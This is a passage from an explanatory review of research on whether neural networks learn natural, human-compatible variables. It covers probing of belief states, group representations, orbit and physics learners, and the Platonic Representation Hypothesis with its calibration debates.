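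A fluid simulator would be a cleaner test than an image editor in one respect, because anyone can measure its accuracy and how much compute it uses without asking whether its variables look familiar. It would therefore provide evidence about abstractability but not human-compatibility. According to Wentworth's 2025 report, natural latents may indicate which variables belong in a system's high-level laws, but they don't supply the laws or a way to fill in realistic fine detail once the high-level variables are known. A simulator needs the laws to get from one moment to the next, so the project could have stalled even if fluids have excellent natural latents.

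At the end of 2024, Wentworth said that he and Lorell were working on another image-generator project that they might write about later. His report a year later gives no result from that project. He wrote that their main focus had moved beyond natural latents to finding the next piece of the theory, and he described the study of how networks represent the world's structure as wide open. Some readers were unimpressed, including one who thought the pair had looked at a few examples and jumped straight to a general theory, and who asked for concrete evidence that natural latents would be useful.

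### Why images and not text

Most researchers who study the insides of networks work on language models, and Wentworth considers this a mistake. He cares about patterns in the physical world, and thinks they are much easier to get to from patterns in pixels than from patterns in text. A statistical link between the human parts and the dog parts of photographs shows fairly directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people, whereas a link between the words "human" and "dog" has some complicated relationship to actual humans and dogs.

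Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that an image is a messy grid of pixels showing a three-dimensional scene from a single angle, whereas text is already divided into meaningful units. Wentworth answered that this division is what he wants to understand, so starting with text would skip the main problem. Another reader argued that the choice hardly matters for most current questions about how networks learn, since both kinds of data contain so much of the world's structure. A third reported that many techniques work better on larger and more capable language models, although others doubted this. Someone also suggested trying Wentworth's ideas on vastly oversized image models.

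For testing human-compatibility, Wentworth's case for using image generators rather than language models is the stronger one. Language models learn from text that people have already organised by human concepts, so finding those concepts in the model is little evidence that they reflect the structure of the world. Pixels contain much less of this human organisation. The advantage shrinks if the image generator also learns from captions, as generators that respond to written prompts do. Photographs aren't neutral either, because people usually photograph things they have words for.

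### What a failed application shows

An editor based on natural latents could fail because networks don't represent the world through natural latents, or because those latents aren't human concepts. It could also fail because the search algorithm was poor, the approximations were too crude or the programmers made a mistake. The last three are far more likely in a speedrun, which is probably why the authors learned so little from this one.

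Success in such a test would be much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks the hypothesis is 50% likely, and that a crude editor has a 10% chance of working if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. A working editor would raise their confidence to 83%, while a failed one would lower it only to 48%. The image editor's failure is therefore very weak evidence against the hypothesis, but for the same reason, supporters can't count each failed attempt as a serious test that the hypothesis has survived.

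Other researchers have since had more success in controlling image generators from the inside, which makes it even more likely that the method was the problem. They use sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, in *One-Step is Enough*, extracted such features from the image generators SDXL and FLUX and used them to edit pictures live. *Painting with concepts*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a tool that lets people edit pictures through a generator's internal features. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study how recognisable concepts form while a network turns random noise into a picture.

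Image generators contain features that people recognise and can use as controls. This gives some support to human-compatibility, though it is weaker evidence because SDXL and FLUX work from written prompts. It gives no support to the mathematics of natural latents, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to find features that are rarely active, and its training doesn't test for mediation or redundancy. A feature that adds a beard when turned up may or may not be a natural latent over the patches of a face. An experimenter could find out by measuring its mediation and redundancy errors.

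A failed search would also be more informative if the experimenters had first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They could train a generator on computer-drawn scenes in which they had set the position of every head, and check that the method recovers those positions. If it worked there and then failed on a comparable generator trained on photographs, a bad algorithm would be a much less plausible explanation for the failure.

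## Training learners in worlds whose correct variables are known

The convergence experiment that Wentworth proposed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* trains learners in a simulated world whose ground-truth variables are known, because the experimenter either built them in or derived them from the world's rules. In a computer-drawn scene, for example, the experimenter knows where every head is because they put it there. The experiment tests whether the learners encode these variables and use them. Many researchers have since run similar experiments, though mostly to answer other questions.

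### Probing

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a simple formula that predicts a variable from a network's internal activity. For each input, a network produces a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. A linear probe multiplies each number aᵢ by a fixed weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

f̂ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

The researcher knows the true value f for every input and chooses the probe's weights to minimize its prediction errors. Ideally, they then test the probe on inputs not used to choose the weights. The usual score, R², is the share of the variation in f that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average of f.

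The probe has to be simple because the raw input often determines the variable already. A powerful probe could compute the variable itself, so a high score would not show that the network represents it. A linear probe can compute very little, but it may miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form.

A probe can predict a variable perfectly from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that variable to produce its output. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activity in the directions that the probe found, for instance by copying in values from a different input, and check whether the output changes as expected. They can also delete that part of the activity and measure how much worse the network performs.

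### Beliefs about a hidden state

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and emits a symbol at every step, and the network receives only the symbols. Their main example, Mess3, has three states. At each step, the state has a 90% chance of staying the same and otherwise switches to one of the other two. The resulting state then emits its own letter (A, B or C) 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time.

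An ideal observer of these letters would keep track of three probabilities, one for each state, which together make up the observer's belief. Suppose all three start at a third. After an A, they become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A raises the first probability to 0.97, but a B changes the belief to 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. The general rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the old belief, η′ is the new one, and T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting the symbol x. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that follow from all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

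Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to these beliefs. The probe's predictions reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each string had the wrong one, the probe put every string near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of the fitting.

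The Mess3 result could have a simpler explanation. In Mess3, beliefs correspond one-to-one with the probabilities of the next letter, so any network that predicts the next letter well needs nearly the same information just before its output. The team's other process avoids this problem. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction for the next bit and differ only about later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The probe needed activity from all the layers at once, because no single layer contained the whole pattern.

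The belief is the smallest summary of the past that preserves all the information the past carries about the future. If the past and the future are the two parts of the system, the belief has no mediation error. It generally isn't a natural latent, because it can't be recovered exactly from the future. But every summary of the past that is sufficient for perfect prediction determines the belief, so an accurate predictor must contain that information somewhere. It is surprising that a linear probe can read it, because accuracy alone doesn't require this. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly, but in which the beliefs are not linearly readable. Training therefore favours a linearly readable form.

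### Whether the networks use the beliefs

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network. It compared a plain linear probe, a "ridge" probe that penalises large weights, and a method that searches for the directions in which interventions have the right effect, regardless of how well the beliefs can be read from them. The table gives mean squared errors.

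| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an intervention | Angle from the directions found by direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The plain probe read the belief most accurately, but changing the activity in its directions had almost no effect on the output. The other two methods show that the network does use the belief. The plain probe failed because of how it assigns weights. In the directions that matter for the calculation, each weight is

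w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the variable, σ² is how much the activity varies in that direction, n is the number of examples, and λ is the penalty, which is zero for a plain probe. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, although the activity there barely changes. With λ/n at 0.01, the weight falls to about 0.1. More data would not have helped, because Emneby and colleagues had already included every string of up to eight letters.

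Such interventions are easy to score in a hidden Markov model because the model's rules determine the correct output. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) specifies the target in advance. If an intervention makes the network represent the state as B, the network's prediction for the current symbol should equal B's emission probabilities. The target should not include the next state transition, which affects only the following symbol.

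The later paper *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Both developed representations with largely the same geometry. This supports convergence across designs, but the networks were trained on the same data with the same goal.

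Large language models have had much broader training. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that they form such beliefs about a hidden Markov process when its output appears in their prompt. Replacing the belief inside one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, shifted its predictions towards those the new belief implied, while a control with random beliefs did not.

### Worlds with several parts

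Some of these experiments bear on discreteness because they test whether networks represent separate things separately. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint output of two simulated agents that react to each other. If each agent has three memory states and one of them has three possible actions, tracking every combination takes up to 26 numbers, but tracking the agents separately takes at most 10. The trained networks tracked them separately, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each agent's beliefs. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Interventions did not work well for every process they tried.

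The separation may come partly from the learner. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that when a world doesn't split into independent parts, transformers begin with a representation that treats it as if it did. This makes them less accurate, and they add the missing dimensions only gradually. Two transformers could therefore agree on a division that the world lacks, at least early in training. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of data streams can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so such a description is evidence of two real parts only if it is much shorter than the alternatives.

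### Group composition

Even networks with the same design, data and goal can learn different variables. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. For example, the group S₅ contains the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, a and b, and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying both in sequence.

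One way to solve this is to replace each reordering g with a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. Apart from a trivial one, S₅ has six basic sets of such matrices, out of which all others can be built. The simplest, "sign", uses only the numbers +1 and −1, depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another, "standard", uses 4-by-4 matrices. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

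ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the correct answer.

The network they studied most closely used the sign and standard sets, which together explained 84.8% of the variation in its scores for the 120 possible answers. Deleting the product of the standard matrices from its activity raised its loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the roughly 4.8 expected from random guessing. Deleting the unexplained 15% of the scores made no difference. These results are stronger evidence that the network uses these sets than a probe can provide, because they account for nearly everything the network does.

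Chughtai and colleagues found the same method in two network designs and seven groups, but the matrices the networks learned varied. They trained 50 networks on S₅ that differed only in the random seed used to generate their initial weights. Most learned two sets of matrices, typically the sign and standard sets. Some learned more, several learned sets of 5-by-5 matrices, and none learned the 6-by-6 set. Simplicity didn't explain well which sets they learned. The networks learned the standard set more often than a variant of the same size, even though the variant would have performed better for the same total size of weights.

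This result counts against the strongest form of convergence, because the networks had the same inputs, environment, constraints and goal, so none of the usual explanations for divergence applies. But it fits the version that Chan, Lang and Jenner describe, in which learners draw different subsets from a small common set. It also fits discreteness, since the networks used whole sets of matrices and no blends. However, a theorem guarantees that the list of basic sets is finite, so networks that use this method could not have produced an ever-growing collection. The task also has no noise and no distant parts, and several of the sets are each sufficient to solve it. No redundancy like that of temperature across a gas favours one set over the others.

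### Planetary orbits

Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, F = Gm₁m₂/r². In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits will also learn the force law that explains them.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and velocities), and examined how it generalised. They chose this method over an ordinary probe because a network's activity can contain many variables that the network doesn't use. A network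 that relies on the Newtonian state should treat similar states alike, but this one often treated them differently, and it often treated different states alike.

The model also failed to learn forces. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, its force predictions were poor. The team then trained it on force strengths in 10,000 systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of galaxies. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state.

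Force strength may be an unfair target. It is proportional to the planet's mass, but the planet's positions reveal very little about that mass because it has almost no effect on an orbit around a much heavier sun. Acceleration would have been fairer. The choice of target wouldn't explain all the failures, because the team found similar ones in the board game Othello, where the moves completely determine the board position. They scored how often a network gave the same answer for two games that had reached the same position, and how often it gave different answers for different positions. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 on the first measure and 0.84 on the second, while one trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. The trained networks tended to lump together positions with the same legal next moves. That grouping suits predicting the next move, so the training goal affected which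 categories the networks applied to new tasks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the training choices behind the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear probe could read a bin's location from its code with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away.

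The network then made accurate predictions, but the variables it represented depended on how many past positions it could use. When it could use the last 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian model. The Keplerian model made more accurate predictions.

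In this simulation, two successive positions are enough in principle to determine the whole orbit, so both networks had enough information for either description. They differed in a constraint, but on Wentworth's account, sufficiently capable learners should converge despite such differences. These are narrow learners, so the result doesn't refute him. It also comes only from probing, since Liu and colleagues did not alter the activity that encodes the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed accordingly.

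They treat Newton's variables as the right ones, but those variables don't always meet the definition of a natural latent. If the parts of the system are two separate stretches of one orbit, either stretch determines the orbit's size, shape, orientation and timing. Once these are known, neither stretch provides any more information about the other, so the natural latent is Kepler's variables with the timing added. The force at one moment omits much of the information the stretches share. Newton's law is common to different planets, but Liu and colleagues used the same law and the same strength of gravity throughout, and a quantity that never varies carries no information. An experimenter would have to vary the strength of gravity between solar systems for a network to benefit from representing it separately.

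### Equivalent theories and unfamiliar variables

Physicists can correctly describe the same motion in several ways. One uses the sum of a system's kinetic and potential energy (the Hamiltonian), another uses the difference (the Lagrangian), and each has its own rules for deriving the motion. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either description. For each physical system, the network learns a function S of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all systems, then predicts the acceleration by combining 172 expressions built mostly from the derivatives of S.

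For a mass on a spring, one expression would have been enough, but a network used about 42, most of which rose and fell together. Fu and colleagues then trained 50 networks with different random seeds. The networks' weights varied widely, but the main pattern of activity in the final layer was highly correlated across networks, and they concluded that the networks had learned similar theories. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the expressions in that layer add up to the acceleration, which is the same for every accurate network. Their main pattern would probably be similar whatever theory each network had learned.

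When the networks were trained on only a spring or a pendulum, over 90% of them learned something like the Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added gravity and then relativistic springs, most networks switched to something like the Lagrangian, and they used fewer expressions. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian matched the network's activity with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. Among 1,000 networks, the share that had been accurate at every stage kept falling, although some that failed on an easy system recovered after training on harder ones.

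Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this kind of narrowing as learners become more general. But the experiment's design may have determined the result. Every network had to derive motion from a single function, and the networks received positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian. The Hamiltonian requires a particular kind of momentum, which can be hard to calculate from velocity. The order of training also mattered, since networks that started with harder systems relied on different expressions.

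Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, gave their networks much less help, supplying only videos of nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. One network learned to predict the next two frames from the previous two, compressing each pair into a shorter list of numbers on the way. The team then estimated how many dimensions these lists filled by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grew with distance. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. Another network then compressed each list into as many variables as the estimated number of dimensions.

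A double pendulum needs only four variables, an angle and a speed for each arm, though a video frame of one contains 49,152 numbers. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of variables at 4.7, according to a Columbia Engineering press release (2022). They rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs, and so got the correct answer of four. They obtained 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the correct numbers for these.

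Two of the four variables the program found for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles of its arms. The team compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but could not identify them. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones. The four variables contained mostly familiar information, since a small extra network could recover both angles from them to within about 10°. The form of the variables was arbitrary because the training did not favor the two angles over, for example, their sum and difference.

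The results therefore support abstractability, but they show no convergence on particular variables, even between runs of the same program. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) builds on this method and explicitly aims to find variables that people can interpret.

### Design rules for a better test

None of these experiments combines everything that a test of convergence needs. Most give every learner the same data and the same goal, so they can't show whether the learners would still agree if either changed. The orbit world could be adapted fairly easily to vary both. Some learners might receive a planet's position, and others only how brightly the sun lights it, which depends on its distance from the sun. Some would predict the next observation, and others the date of the planet's next closest approach to the sun. The experimenter would calculate the natural latents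 for each sensor before training. Brightness reveals an orbit's size, shape and timing but not its orientation, so the hypothesis would predict that all the learners should represent the first three, but only those given positions should represent orientation.

The world should also contain alternative variables that are useful in training but are not natural latents. In Othello, the set of legal next moves turned out to be such a variable, though nobody had planned it. In the orbit world, the experimenter could make planets on larger orbits usually bluer, then break the link later so that a learner relying on colour would fail. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests alternatives inside language models by comparing an ideal observer's beliefs with simpler methods, such as predicting from the last one or two symbols. For each method, it measures how well a probe can read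 the method's predictions from the model's activity and how strongly the same part of the activity affects the output.

The possibility that learners store mixtures of the correct variables is harder to rule out. If a linear probe can read an orbit's size and its timing, it can read any weighted sum of them equally well, so probes can't test discreteness, however high their scores. The gear-wear test of discreteness could be adapted to orbits by giving each learner too little capacity for all the variables, so that it has to drop some or store mixtures.

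Researchers have to fix the threshold for success in advance because the same result can be used to support opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues counted an R² of 0.9 as only partial knowledge of the force, but someone hoping to find Newton's laws might have called it a success. A reasonable rule would require that, in, say, nine out of ten learners that predict equally well, probes reach an R² of 0.95 in new solar systems and interventions close 90% of the gap to the correct output. The same probes should score much lower on untrained networks. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing a probe's penalty by how well interventions work, so researchers who do this should reserve some interventions for the final test.

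### The objection that designers build in the answer

A simulated orbit depends on a few numbers because a programmer wrote it that way, so being able to predict it from a few numbers is no evidence that the real world is abstractable. Tests of human-compatibility in simulations have the same problem, because designers naturally choose variables that people already use.

The objection has less force against tests of convergence, because building a variable into a world doesn't put it into the learner. Vafa and colleagues built in Newton's laws and did not find them in their network. The variables that experimenters derive from a world's rules can also surprise them, as with the fractal in Mess3, which nobody programmed in. Riechers and colleagues used processes for which no finite classical model works, and the networks found compact models that resemble the mathematics of quantum theory.

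However, probes find only the variables that experimenters think to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Two networks might agree on a variable that nobody considered, or encode the expected one but rely mainly on something else. Chughtai and colleagues reduced this risk by checking that their explanation accounted for almost all of the network's output. Chen and colleagues avoided it by counting variables without naming them, but then could not identify half of the double pendulum's variables.

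A stronger design would simulate only low-level parts, such as thousands of colliding molecules, with no temperature variable in the program. One team would calculate the natural latents from the simulation, while another searched the trained learners for the variables they use, without knowing the first team's result. If learners with different sensors and goals used temperature, it could not be because the programmer had written that variable into the simulation.

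## Whether networks grow more alike across models, senses and scale

In a simulated world, researchers know which variables to look for inside a network. They have no such list for Wikipedia or photographs, so when they compare large networks, they usually ask instead whether two networks represent the same items as similar.

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from comparisons of networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that neural networks with different training data, goals and even senses are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Its name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, and networks supposedly recover the same model of that world as they improve.

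The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns particular variables, such as temperature, which an experimenter could in principle work out from the world without examining any learner. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis resembles its convergence part, but concerns the whole pattern of similarities among items, and researchers test it by comparing networks with one another. A positive result is therefore some evidence for convergence, but gives little information about whether the networks' shared model consists of natural latents.

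### Two ways to score similarity

One can picture the list of numbers with which a network represents an item as a point in space. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, and their axes are arbitrary, so researchers compare the similarities between items instead. For each network, they fill in a table K with the inner product of every pair of items:

Kᵢⱼ = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩.

The inner product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers use captioned pictures. Row i of one table is for a picture, and row i of the other is for its caption.

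Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables as wholes. The researcher first centres each table, so that its entries measure how items differ from the average item. They then multiply the matching entries of the centred tables K̄ and L̄, add up the products, and divide by a term that removes the effect of overall scale:

CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² × Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²).

The result is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale. Every pair of items affects the result, even if the two are unrelated. Huh and colleagues thought this too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

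They preferred a score based on mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, the researcher lists its k nearest items in each network, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all the items. Suppose an image network and a language model each arrange five items along a line:

| Item | Position by picture | Position by caption | Two nearest by picture | Two nearest by caption | Shared |
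|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Car | 8 | 9 | lorry, cat | lorry, wolf | 1 |
| Lorry | 10 | 11 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

The image network puts the dog beside the wolf, which looks like it, while the language model puts the dog beside the cat, which is also a pet. With k = 2, the lists share 8 of 10 entries, so the score is 0.8. With k = 1, only the car and the lorry have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and the score falls to 0.4. Random lists would score 0.5 on average with k = 2 and 0.25 with k = 1. With k = 4, every list contains all the other items, so the score is always 1. When k is large relative to the number of items, the score therefore shows only whether the networks form the same broad groups, here animals and vehicles.

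When the items lie on a line, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.86 here, mostly because of the gap between the animals and the vehicles. The neighbour score ignores distances. If a second image network were a copy of the first with both vehicles 92 units further away, every item would keep its neighbours and the score would be 1, but CKA would be 0.93.

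### The original findings

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks by how much they agreed on each photograph's ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 other image tasks each could solve. The networks that solved the most tasks were the most alike. However, about three-quarters of the networks were versions of one older design and differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weak networks may have differed more from one another because their training images did.

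The team also compared 17 image networks with language models from three families, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions and again taking ten neighbours. For each pair of networks, they scored every combination of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the image networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better image networks also matched language models more closely.

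The scores were low, however. The highest was about 0.16 out of 1, so a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. By chance they would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

They suggested three reasons for networks to converge. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing items that occur together from items that don't. With enough data, the similarities in such a network approach

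⟨f(xₐ), f(x_b)⟩ = log [P(xₐ|x_b) / P(xₐ)] + constant.

The logarithm measures how much more likely one item becomes when the other is present. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do. Both networks then learn the same table of similarities, apart from a constant.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a similar theorem for networks that learn by predicting one view of a scene from another. If two senses show the same world and the training pairs link the same states of it, the networks trained on each sense have the same representations up to a rotation.

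Real pictures and sentences share only some of their information. Huh and colleagues point out that a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech, and that words may not convey what it is like to watch an eclipse. They expect the amount of shared information to limit how closely networks can match, and found that more detailed captions raised the scores. The natural abstraction hypothesis would also predict a limit, because if a picture and its caption are two parts of one system, a natural latent contains only what can be recovered from either one alone. A score well below 1 is therefore not in itself evidence against convergence.

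### Translation without a dictionary

A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one encoder's embeddings could be translated into another's without examples of the same passage embedded by both. Its translator, vec2vec, learned from one encoder's embeddings of a million short passages and another's embeddings of a different million.

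The translator was trained to produce embeddings that a second network could not tell from real ones. Translating an embedding there and back also had to return the original, and translation had to preserve the similarities between passages. These requirements single out the right translation only if the two clouds of embeddings have matching irregularities. If both clouds were perfect spheres, the translator could rotate one to any angle and still meet every requirement, while pairing each passage with the wrong counterpart.

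Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new passages and, for each one, found the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the target encoder. The nearest embedding came from the same passage 82–100% of the time. Some of these matches were easy, because three of the five encoders started from the same network, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Embeddings from encoders with different starting points almost never matched without translation, but with it they matched at least 82% of the time.

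This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, since picking one passage out of 8,192 requires a fairly detailed match. But the method was fragile. The team had to train each translator several times and keep the best. For one pair of encoders, dropping any one of three training requirements reduced accuracy to zero. For the same pair, reducing one encoder's data from a million embeddings to 50,000 lowered accuracy only to 81%, but reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%.

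Translation also worked less well on unfamiliar material. Translators trained on Wikipedia text mostly did well on tweets, but on medical records their accuracy was as low as 1% for some pairs of encoders. For those pairs, the right record still ranked on average between about 1,000th and 1,400th of 8,192, well above the middle. The translators were less reliable with CLIP, a network that learns from pictures paired with text, where accuracy ranged from 0 to 72%.

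Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same training goal and kind of data. Their main experiments used such networks and therefore show convergence among fairly similar learners. Results were much weaker for CLIP, whose training differed more.

### Chance similarity in wide and deep networks

Large networks can look alike for purely statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two. The first is width, the number of values in each representation. If two networks produce d random numbers for each of n items, with no relation between them, their CKA is not zero but roughly

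d / (n + d).

With 1,024 items and 4,096 numbers per item, the baseline is 0.8. Real representations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which lowers it, but wider networks still tend to have higher scores. Width has no such effect on the neighbour score, whose chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 in the Wikipedia test.

The second is depth. Comparing every layer of a 24-layer network with every layer of a 32-layer network produces 768 scores. If researchers report only the best match, deeper networks can look more alike because they have more chances to score high by chance.

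Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. They repeated the whole search over layers on hundreds of shuffled versions and found a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If s is the real score, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80, for example, becomes 0.25.

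Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45, but the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They also found that the networks matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the items were. They proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

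*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a global score that ignores distances, based on the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This score also rose with capability after calibration. The paper then gives less credit to shared neighbours whose distances differ between the networks. When a 10% difference in distance reduced a match's credit to about 39%, the average neighbour score fell to 39% of its original level and the global score to 35%. Stricter versions also flattened the trend with capability. On this evidence, the networks have similar relations between items at both local and global scales, but not similar distances.

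Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found a weakness in the global score. The shortest connecting network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the two networks shared. The global score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the local score with k = 1.

Shi and colleagues also argued that global convergence remains possible. The threshold τ rises with the number of directions along which a representation varies, so calibrating the best score over all layers can penalise larger networks too heavily. For one family of language models, this calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When they instead compared fixed middle or final layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend. Whether networks converge on the same overall distances is therefore unresolved.

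Networks can have a high CKA without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Untrained networks with similar designs probably score highly because they pass on similarities already present in their input. A raw CKA of 0.6 between two trained networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score for untrained ones.

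### Coarse and fine neighbourhoods

The agreement about neighbours remains after calibration, but the original test had only 1,024 items. In a collection that small, the nearest picture to a red sports car might simply be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

For one image network and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. The overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. With more items available, the image network's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

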